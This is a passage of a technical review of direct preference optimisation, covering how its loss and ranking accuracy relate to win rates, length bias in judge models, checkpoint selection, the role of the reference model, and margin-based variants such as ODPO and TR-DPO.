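Counterexamples show that the loss can mislead, but not how often. In the study that produced the hump-shaped win-rate curves, Rafailov and colleagues also plotted each model's win rate against its reward accuracy and its loss. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, because larger models fitted the data better and wrote better summaries. IPO models of the same size showed no visible relationship between reward accuracy and win rate. The results for the loss were similar.

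The runs used different values of β, which may confound the loss results. The same shift towards the chosen response gives a lower loss when β is larger, so pooling the runs could hide a real relationship between loss and quality. This can't explain the result for reward accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the margin. However, with 256 prompts per evaluation, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes weak correlations hard to detect.

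In a single run, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data for one epoch and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses from each of several checkpoints. While the model's weights were close to their starting values, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so the drop in win rate wasn't ordinary overfitting.

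In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate were more closely correlated when the factor was large. They suspect that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. If so, a metric that works well early in a run can become misleading later. This damage may also partly explain why Rafailov and colleagues found no overall correlation, since their data included models from both sides of the peak.

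Ranking accuracy may matter little for chat performance. Zephyr, for example, did well on chat benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues found that it gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs from another dataset, or 54% after correcting for length. Its accuracy was low partly because DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking inherited from the reference model.

### Newer models

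All of those correlations come from Pythia models. The most thorough test on recent models is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, by Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026). They trained five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) with many combinations of learning rate and β, and evaluated them on four chat benchmarks and seven benchmarks with fixed answers.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination of settings would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons with the worst one and 73.3% with the SFT model. The worst combinations did worse than the SFT model, so DPO with bad settings can make a model worse.

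Mahadik and colleagues tested whether validation loss is a good guide to choosing settings. For each of the five models, they took the settings with the lowest final validation loss and placed the resulting score on a scale from 0 (the best settings) to 1 (the worst). The average on the chat benchmarks was 0.62, closer to the worst settings than to the best. For the smallest model, the settings with the lowest loss scored worst.

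The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

| Model size | Lower validation loss and chat scores | Chat benchmarks with one another | Two judge models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.27 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 14 billion | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

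The loss contains some information at most sizes, but it is a weak and erratic predictor. Holding β fixed, which removes the confounder in the earlier study, didn't help much. The correlation between lower loss and the average over all eleven benchmarks still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the variation may be chance.

Evidence from agents is more limited but consistent with this. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The best indicator of a good checkpoint was whether the chosen responses had a positive implicit reward, meaning that the trained model gave them a higher probability than the reference model did. Reward margin and reward accuracy were less informative.

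That rule would have failed on Reddit summaries, where win rates rose as the chosen responses became less likely. Unlike a summary, a step in a booking system often has only one correct version, which probably explains the difference.

The problem also occurs in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports SFT runs in which held-out loss was lowest near step 600, but two of the models were most accurate at step 1,396. For its DPO runs, the team selected checkpoints by accuracy on development tasks instead of by loss.

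### Judge models and human raters

The obvious alternative to training metrics is to measure win rates, and a judge model makes this practical. The 2023 DPO paper tested whether GPT-4 was a fair substitute for human judges. It compared three sets of summaries with those PPO produced at temperature 0, using two prompts for GPT-4. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged which summary better covered the important information. With the other, it also judged which was more concise.

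| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

People and GPT-4 ranked the three sets in the same order. But people preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 54% of the time with the concise prompt and only 47% with the simple one. With 272 human responses, the 58% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is compatible with the concise prompt's result but not the simple prompt's. The paper used the concise prompt for its main results because GPT-4 otherwise liked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

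In the comparison between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with one another 65% of the time. These similar rates overstate how well GPT-4 can replace a human rater, because they don't separate individual taste from consistent bias. Differences in individual taste tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a single judge that consistently favours long answers makes the same error every time, and more prompts won't remove it.

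*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement between a judge model and people. It tested plain DPO alongside its own variant on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Plain DPO's win rate on summaries was 61.2% according to the judge model and 60.5% according to people. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the figures were 65.5% and 64.7%.

People rated only 200 items per task, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. Agreement on individual items was looser. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.61 between the judge and people, so they ordered roughly four in five pairs the same way. They tended to disagree about fluent claims with little support, especially on obscure subjects, which the judge sometimes rewarded and people marked down. The paper has some arithmetic errors elsewhere, including an estimate of DPO's carbon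 emissions that is twice what its own inputs imply, so its figures need some caution.

A second judge model is a less expensive way to check the rankings. Mahadik and colleagues scored the same responses with a Qwen model and a Gemma model, and the two ranked the training settings almost identically except at the smallest model size, where the responses may have been too similar for the judges to tell apart. Agreement between judges makes it unlikely that the rankings depend on one model's quirks, but both judges may share a bias, such as a preference for length.

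### Longer answers

DPO makes answers longer, and judge models tend to reward longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. The chosen responses were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

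In one study, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own, longer responses. Testing on held-out pairs therefore wouldn't have revealed the reward's dependence on length.

The judge's preference for long answers distorts measurements of training progress. In the dialogue experiment with β = 0.1, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same time, and after that only length and KL divergence kept increasing. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly exploits this preference and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. This could explain why dialogue performance peaked so early in the 2023 DPO paper.

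Their repair changes the reward margin m inside the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction. If α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the correction adds 1 to the margin, so at the start of training the pair's gradient weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The policy learns less from pairs in which the longer response was chosen and more from pairs in which the shorter one was.

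With this correction, answers stayed close to the SFT model's in length, and the win rate rose steadily over two epochs instead of peaking early. Final win rates at the same β didn't differ significantly, but that comparison understates the benefit because GPT-4 favours the longer answers of plain DPO. Among models with answers of similar length, the correction raised win rates by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% on summaries. It doesn't eliminate over-optimisation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another fix, which changes how the loss computes likelihoods, and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter and better performance.

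One can also correct for length in the evaluation instead of the model. AlpacaEval 2 reports length-controlled win rates, which come from a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. In early 2024, the best open models matched strong proprietary ones on AlpacaEval's raw win rate but lagged well behind after this adjustment, and Park and colleagues suspect that DPO was partly responsible.

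Controlling for length leaves other biases in place, such as a preference for confident prose. It may also remove part of a real improvement if some questions need longer answers.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer has to generate responses from several checkpoints and compare them. Zhang and Ranganath recommend selecting DPO checkpoints by win rate. This evaluation can take a lot of compute. Mahadik and colleagues used about 8,500 GPU-hours for training and 3,400 for evaluation.

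Short runs can reduce the compute needed to choose settings. About 30% of the way through training, the rankings of settings already correlated with the final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90 on all eleven benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the settings that led at that point were also the best at the end. Reusing settings from the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have given the worst result of those compared.

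Settings didn't transfer reliably between datasets either. For the two largest models, the settings that worked best on the main preference dataset were the worst of nine on UltraFeedback. Early results are more useful for ruling out bad settings than for choosing the best ones, because an aggressive run can do best at first and then over-optimise.

No single benchmark is enough for choosing a model. At 4 billion parameters, scores on the chat benchmarks were best at a learning rate of 0.0000004, while scores on the benchmarks with fixed answers were best at five times that rate. Mahadik and colleagues advise developers who want a better chat model to select on several chat benchmarks, then use the fixed-answer benchmarks to check whether the model has lost other abilities. They recommend human evaluation before any important deployment if two judges disagree about the ranking.

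Chance also affects which checkpoint is selected. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50%, and each is tested on its own set of 256 prompts. The highest measured win rate will be about 55% on average. Developers should therefore test the selected checkpoint again on new prompts, preferably with a judge other than the model that labelled the training data. They should also report the length of its answers alongside the win rate.

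### Do objectives that target the win rate work better?

The theoretical case against DPO seems to favour RLHF. Zhang and Ranganath classify RLHF as a form of win-rate optimisation because its objective can improve only through a higher win rate (in one of the variants they allow) or a smaller divergence from the reference model. If the reward model is learned, this holds only as far as its scores reflect real preferences.

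One study trained Pythia 2.8B on two dialogue datasets, using the same judge model to label the data and score the results so that a mismatch between judges could not affect the comparison. It also calculated the win rate each method would achieve if training reached its theoretical optimum. SFT and DPO with a large β came close to their predicted win rates, but RLHF and DPO with a small β fell well short.

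To test whether an inaccurate reward model was responsible, Zhang and Ranganath replaced it with the judge itself, and results got worse. On Anthropic's dialogue data, RLHF's win rate against the starting model ranged from 55% to 70% with the learned reward model, depending on β, and from 42% to 55% with the judge. They conclude that the difficulty lies in optimisation. In their account, RLHF has the best objective but is the hardest to train, SFT has the weakest objective but is the easiest to train, and DPO falls in between on both.

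For RLHF and its variants, runs with a lower training loss tended to have higher win rates on test prompts across all the settings, whereas neither β nor the source of the preference estimates had a clear effect. Developers who use RLHF can therefore run training several times with different random seeds and use the loss to spot the runs that failed, which DPO's loss doesn't allow. The experiments used one small model and a standard PPO implementation. Given how much Xu and colleagues' PPO results improved with tuning, a more carefully tuned implementation might have come closer to its predicted win rate.

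## Dependence on the reference model

In DPO, the reference model is meant to keep the policy from moving too far, and it serves as the baseline against which the loss measures each pair. It also takes up memory and computing time.

The extra memory and computation are the easiest part of this dependence to reduce. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the reference model doubles memory use and the number of forward passes (single runs of a text through the network). The savings measured in *SimPO* (2024) were smaller. A variant of DPO without a reference model cut run time by roughly 20% and GPU memory by about 10%. The reference model needs no gradients or optimiser state, which take up much of the memory in training. Because its weights never change, a developer can also compute its log-probabilities once before training and then unload it. The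 reference model's roles as anchor and baseline matter more because they affect what the policy learns.

### Ranking errors that survive training

Let c be the amount by which the reference model prefers the rejected response:

c = log( π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )

The DPO loss for the pair is then

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) + βc )

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the log ratio in this formula is at least zero. From this, Chen and colleagues proved that the ranking is correct if and only if the loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc).

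In the worked example, c is 5 and β is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.474. The run that stopped early had a loss of 0.598 and still ranked the pair wrongly, while the full run reached 0.313 and ranked it correctly. If c were 50, the threshold would be 0.0067. DPO's gradient weight for the pair would fall from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.0067 as well by the time the policy reached that threshold, so the pair would have almost no effect on training just before its ranking changed.

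IPO has a stricter limit because its loss targets a fixed shift in the log-odds relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1 that shift is 5, so a policy that fits the loss perfectly still misranks every pair where c, the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response, is above 5.

Even ideal training can leave errors in place. If a proportion p of raters prefer the chosen response and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy under either DPO or RLHF satisfies

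π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = ( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β)

With p = 80% and β = 0.1, the last factor shifts the log-odds by 13.9. That is enough to correct an error of 5 in the reference model's log-odds, but not an error of 50. Correcting an error of 50 would require more than 99.3% of raters to agree with β = 0.1, but 63% would be enough with β = 0.01.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to estimate how accurate several public models would be after ideal training, and compared the estimates with the models' real accuracy on pairs that four people had rated. Zephyr's real accuracy was 42%, while its median ideal accuracy across five values of β was 99%. The SFT model it started from had ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly, so DPO had hardly changed the figure. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, had a real accuracy of 40% and also a median ideal accuracy of 99%.

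The ideal accuracy figures are rough. Chen and colleagues counted a unanimous vote of four as about 99.9% agreement, which is probably too high. They also give 90% as Zephyr's lowest ideal accuracy, which looks too high because at β = 10, the largest value they tried, a unanimous vote would shift the log-odds by only 0.7. At Zephyr's β of 0.1, the same vote would shift them by 69 and a three-to-one vote by 11, so a high ideal accuracy is plausible at that value.

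The team trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were initially wrong when the held-out loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from wider margins on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The pairs with the largest errors were much longer than the easy ones, and their labels were more often debatable.

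### Does a wrong ranking matter?

A reference model that ranks a pair wrongly doesn't necessarily write bad answers. Suppose the chosen response in the worked example has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 60. Their reference log-probabilities of −50 and −45 then average −0.5 and −0.75 per token, so the chosen response is more likely per token and ranks lower only because it is longer. A good long answer can also be phrased in many ways, and the probability is split among them, so any one phrasing may be less likely than a short bad answer.

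Even after correcting for length, Zephyr's accuracy was close to chance and no better than its SFT model's. This suggests that DPO moves the policy's probabilities only a limited distance from their starting values.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for the stronger conclusion that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy prefers the chosen response in every pair. This condition fails when c is at least the true reward gap divided by β. When it fails, DPO can settle on policies that improve on the reference model but still prefer the rejected response, as the policy in the worked example does if training stops early. They propose adding constraints to the RLHF objective so that its optimal policy always ranks the pairs correctly.

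The warning about incomplete training is sound, but the claim about equivalence is too strong. DPO's derivation uses only the difference between two rewards, and its substitution is valid whichever response the optimal policy prefers. DPO and RLHF have the same ideal optimum, even when that optimum ranks a pair wrongly. If a developer considers the wrong ranking a fault, the fault is in the objective that both methods share.

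### How strong the anchor should be

Lowering β makes ranking errors easier to correct but keeps the trained model less close to the reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models: Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, and the SFT version of Mistral 7B from which Zephyr was trained. They trained both on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

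| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 originally used for Zephyr and Tulu 2. The best setting is close to one that fails, since halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 left Tulu 2 worse than it had been before DPO. Ranking accuracy kept rising even as the model got worse, which is further evidence that accuracy doesn't measure quality.

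Liu and colleagues traced the instability to individual tokens. As β fell, a small set of tokens changed far more than the rest, with some becoming tens of thousands of times less likely on average. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, so responses grew longer. The constraint towards the reference model applies to the probability of a whole response, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

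These experiments selected checkpoints by held-out loss, which is a poor guide to win rates, and tested only models of about 7 billion parameters and one smaller model. The exact values of β may not carry over to other models, so the more useful finding is that the best setting is close to a harmful one.

### Choosing a different reference model

DPO's reference model doesn't have to be a copy of the starting policy. Anchoring the policy to the SFT model could limit how good the policy becomes, since the SFT model is the one a developer wants to improve. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference instead and retuned β for each.

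| Reference model | Reference model's own win rate | Mistral after DPO | Tulu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own SFT model | 7.6% or 8.5% | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.6% | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 15.4% | 11.2% |

A stronger reference model helped Mistral when both came from the same base model. Tulu 2 gained 0.7 points with Llama 3 as the reference and got worse with Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model has to resemble the policy, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data, although the Llama 3 result shows that the two needn't use the same tokeniser. The evidence for this is thin, since the 0.7-point gain may be noise.

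Another possible explanation for Mistral's gain is that DPO taught the policy to imitate the preferences of a better model, in which case a developer could have used that model directly. The gain came at β = 1, a very strong constraint towards the reference model, and the trained policy almost matched the reference model without surpassing it.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found that the choice of reference model hardly mattered. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of seven reference models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then with weighted mixtures of all seven. Six of the seven single models beat every mixture on SafeRLHF, and on UltraFeedback they beat all but one. They conclude that the reference model mainly checks grammatical coherence and that the preference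 pairs provide most of the training signal.

They measured only length-corrected ranking accuracy, after one epoch on 5,000 pairs. They didn't evaluate the text the models generated, so the result doesn't contradict the differences in win rate that Liu and colleagues measured.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) runs preference training once, then uses the trained model as the reference model for a second run. If the policy starts again from the SFT model and β = 0.1, a pair whose chosen response gained 10 in log-odds during the first run starts the second with a gradient weight of 0.73, while a pair whose chosen response lost 10 starts with a weight of 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run could learn and less to pairs that conflicted with the rest. Some of the conflicting pairs may be mislabelled.

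### Prompts the reference model already handles well

A strong reference model causes a different problem. When the policy equals the reference model, the reward margin is zero for every pair. With almost any set of labels, DPO can then lower the loss by moving the policy, even if the reference model's answers were already as good as they could be.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) formalise this observation as a theorem in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They divide the prompts into a first set, on which the reference model is already optimal, and a second set, on which it is poor. Under mild conditions on the data, any policy that minimises the loss and gets closer to the optimum on the second set must move away from it on the first. The theorem covers DPO, IPO and a wide family of related losses.

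Suppose people prefer response A to B 80% of the time, and the reference model already writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. DPO's ideal optimum applies the preference again, on top of the reference model's probabilities. With β = 0.5, this multiplies the reference model's odds of 4 to 1 by 4², so the policy writes A 98.5% of the time.

Whether this is a loss depends on the policy's purpose. Hu and colleagues want it to reproduce the variety of human preferences, so for them 80% is correct. A developer who always wants the most popular response would prefer 98.5%. RLHF produces the same shift, so the theorem is mainly a criticism of the reward-maximising objective, which DPO inherits.

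Their alternative, EXPO, separates the anchor from the baseline. One version of the loss is

L = −log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ) − λ E[ log π(y|x) ]

where the expectation runs over responses y sampled from the reference model. The first term has no reference model in it and, given enough labels, is lowest when the policy's odds match people's preferences. The second is an SFT loss that keeps the policy close to the reference model. In the example, both terms favour 80%, so the policy stays where it is. In a toy test with two prompts and three responses to each, EXPO preserved the good prompt while improving the bad one, and DPO and IPO didn't. Hu and colleagues also report higher win rates than DPO's with Pythia 2.8B on dialogue and film reviews, judged by GPT-4.

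### Updating the reference model during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) presents TR-DPO, a method that updates the reference model during training. It uses either a soft update, which mixes a fraction α of the policy's weights into the reference model at every step, or a hard update, which replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy every τ steps.

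Each hard update resets the reward margin to zero and the gradient weight to 0.5. For the earlier pair with c = 50, if the reference model is replaced whenever the log-odds have shifted by 10, the margin never exceeds 1 at β = 0.1 and the weight never falls below 0.27. After five such shifts, the ranking is no longer wrong. With a fixed reference model, the weight would have dropped to 0.0067 by then.

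The table shows results for two versions of Llama 3 8B, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Training | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.5% | 3.2% | 24.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| TR-DPO, soft update | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
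| TR-DPO, hard update | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The gains are large for the base model and small for the instruction-tuned one. Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the set-up of the SimPO paper and reused its DPO figures, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap. Their results with Pythia were less consistent. At 2.8 billion parameters, both versions beat DPO on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. At 6.9 billion, the soft update lost to DPO on both tasks, and at 12 billion, both versions lost narrowly on summaries.

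TR-DPO updates the reference model during training instead of keeping it fixed. With β = 0.1 and an 80% preference for one answer over another, the loss is lowest when the log-odds have shifted by 13.9 from the reference model. Each hard update replaces the reference with the current model, and the same shift is then measured from this new starting point, so the loss doesn't limit the total distance from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this, arguing that distance does no harm if the answers improve. In their tests on provocative prompts, TR-DPO models moved further from the SFT model than DPO models did, but GPT-4 rated them higher at the same KL divergence. Lowering β in ordinary DPO didn't achieve the same result.

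The method also adds a setting to tune. The Pythia experiments used α = 0.6 or τ = 512, while the Llama experiments used α = 0.8 or τ = 32. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that a large τ may not suit small datasets.

### Weakening or removing the reference term

A developer can also weaken the baseline directly by multiplying c by a factor γ between 0 and 1, as Chen and colleagues did in one experiment. With γ = 0.5, the threshold for the worked example rises from 0.474 to 0.576, so the policy corrects the ranking sooner. With γ = 0, the loss no longer depends on the reference model, and the threshold is 0.693 for every pair.

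Liu and colleagues tested DPO without a reference model. They proved that it solves an RLHF problem in which a bonus for varied output replaces the KL penalty, so nothing keeps the policy close to normal language. On Mistral, the method achieved a win rate of 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. It needed a β of 100 to reach even that win rate. Removing the reference model raised ranking accuracy by nine points, to 69.7%, but did not produce better answers.

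Practical reference-free methods therefore replace the reference model with something else. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length and requires a target margin between the two averages. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) drops the reference model from DPO and adds an SFT loss on the chosen response. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) explains that odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the SFT loss with a comparison of the two responses' odds, which merges two training stages into one.

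The SFT term in CPO and ORPO anchors the policy to the chosen responses, so how well it works as an anchor depends on the quality of those responses. SimPO has no explicit anchor, but in its developers' tests the policy's KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. A low learning rate and a short training run can keep a policy near its starting point without a penalty, but then no setting directly controls the distance.

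Other methods beat DPO in some early comparisons because its β was badly chosen. ORPO had outperformed Zephyr, a model trained using DPO with β = 0.1, but Liu and colleagues found that DPO with β = 0.01 beat ORPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 16.3% to 14.7%.

### Controlled comparisons

"A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO" (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, SimPO and a length-corrected version of DPO. The three performed similarly at their best settings. The length-corrected DPO, which keeps the reference model, was less sensitive to its settings than ordinary DPO.

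The largest recent comparison is less favourable to SimPO, at least for small models. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Every preference method used the same code and data. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

| Model size | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
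| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

The low scores at 3 billion parameters come from badly formatted answers, which the strict scoring rejects. SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters is only two points on 1,319 problems, little more than chance could produce. Li attributes part of that lead to better formatting.

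Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, five times each. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO, which has no reference model, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The missing reference model alone can't explain this, because ORPO and CPO don't have one either. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, and CPO didn't differ significantly from DPO.

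SimPO's settings may have put it at a disadvantage. Li lists β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. If the chosen response leads by 0.25 per token, as in the earlier length example, that lead contributes 0.025 to the loss, far less than the target. The gradient weight is then nearly the same for pairs that the policy ranks correctly and pairs that it doesn't.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) appears to show the opposite. On Mistral 7B, DPO averaged 24.3% over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, while SimPO averaged 36.4% and CPO 35.9%. Almost all of the difference came from three benchmarks. On two of them, MMLU-Pro and ARC, DPO scored 11.7% and 22.7%, about the level of random guessing on their multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, it matched SimPO. This pattern suggests that the training run damaged the model's ability to answer in the required form. On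 the second model tested, DPO averaged 44.8%, SimPO 45.5% and CPO 45.3%. The paper's proposed correction raised DPO's average on Mistral to 36.4%, so the collapse was avoidable without switching to a reference-free method.

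## The missing margin between chosen and rejected responses

Unlike SimPO's loss, DPO's loss has no target margin, a gap that training should open between the chosen and rejected responses. A related criticism is that DPO ignores preference strength, or how much better the chosen response is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, point out that annotators may find one response only slightly better than another, or may strongly reject a response because it is toxic.

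Both differ from the reward margin, which measures how far the policy has separated the two responses. A policy can have a large reward margin on a pair that people consider almost a tie.

### What the loss does without a target

The gradient weight in DPO is σ(−m), where m is the reward margin, so it doesn't depend on preference strength. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. In the first, the chosen answer is far better than the rejected one, and the model gives the correct preference a probability of about 50%. In the second, the answers are almost equally good, and the probability is 8%. The gradient weights are 0.5 and 0.92, so the second pair gets almost twice the weight even though its preference hardly matters.

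With many labels per pair, DPO would recover some information about how much better the chosen response is. The loss is lowest at an implicit reward margin of 1.39 if 80% of labels favour the chosen response, and at 4.6 if 99% do. But the level of agreement doesn't measure the strength of the preference. If everyone prefers the version of an answer without a typo, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite reward gap for a trivial improvement.

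The lack of a minimum gap is a weaker criticism, because DPO keeps widening the margin. Its gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on easily separable synthetic pairs, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. Its reward margin reached about 7, where the gradient weight is 0.0009. DPO can therefore produce wide margins without being given a target, but developers have little control over which pairs get them.

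The simplest way to add a target margin γ is to subtract it inside the loss:

L = −log σ( m − γ )

| Reward margin | Gradient weight, DPO | Gradient weight, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

A constant target margin γ shifts the DPO loss curve to the right by γ. When the policy reaches the target, the gradient weight is still 0.5, so training continues to widen the margin. If every label for a pair favours the same response and the policy is flexible enough, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as it does in DPO, whereas IPO's squared loss has a finite target. If the labels conflict, adding the constant leads the policy to overstate the majority preference. For example, when 80% of the labels favour one response, γ = 1 raises the optimal margin from 1.39 to 2.15, which implies a 90% preference under the implicit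 rewards.

*DPO Unchained* (2025) shows that any non-negative target margin can fit a formal model of human choice, so the result doesn't help a developer decide which value to use.

### The margin already in the reference term

An appendix to *SimPO* points out that the reference model already gives DPO a kind of margin. If we measure the gap between the two responses by the policy's own probabilities, the loss subtracts from it β times the reference model's log-odds in favour of the chosen response. This amount differs from pair to pair. It is −0.5 in the worked example, and it would be 2 if those log-odds were 20.

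This hidden margin is a poor substitute for preference strength. It is largest where the reference model already favours the chosen response most, and negative where the reference model favours the rejected response. It also depends on response length.

### Scaling the margin to preference strength

Amini and colleagues' method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), replaces the constant with an amount that depends on the pair:

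L = −log σ( m − Δ ), with Δ = α f( s_w − s_l )

Here s_w and s_l are quality scores for the two responses, f is an increasing function, and α sets the size of the offset. The scores can come from human ratings or a classifier. Amini and colleagues justify the loss with a model of noisy rewards. If each implicit reward has independent Gumbel noise, σ(m − Δ) is the probability that the noisy reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by more than Δ.

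In the main experiments, α is 1 and f is the natural logarithm, so the gradient weight at the start of training is g/(1 + g), where g is the gap between the scores. The weight is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1, 0.5 for a gap of 1 and 0.86 for a gap of 6.

The logarithm of a gap below 1 is negative, so ODPO often lowers the required margin instead of raising it. In the film-review experiment, negative reviews score between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment always have a negative offset, while two with opposite sentiments have an offset between 0 and 0.69. Much of ODPO's effect in this experiment must come from giving less weight to pairs with similar scores.

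The team trained GPT-2 Large on 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 preference pairs and compared the runs by sentiment score and KL divergence. ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs (runs that no other run beat on both measures) with the smallest and largest datasets, and 66% of them with the middle one. In a toxicity test with GPT-Neo 2.7B, DPO barely reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO nearly halved it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to ODPO.

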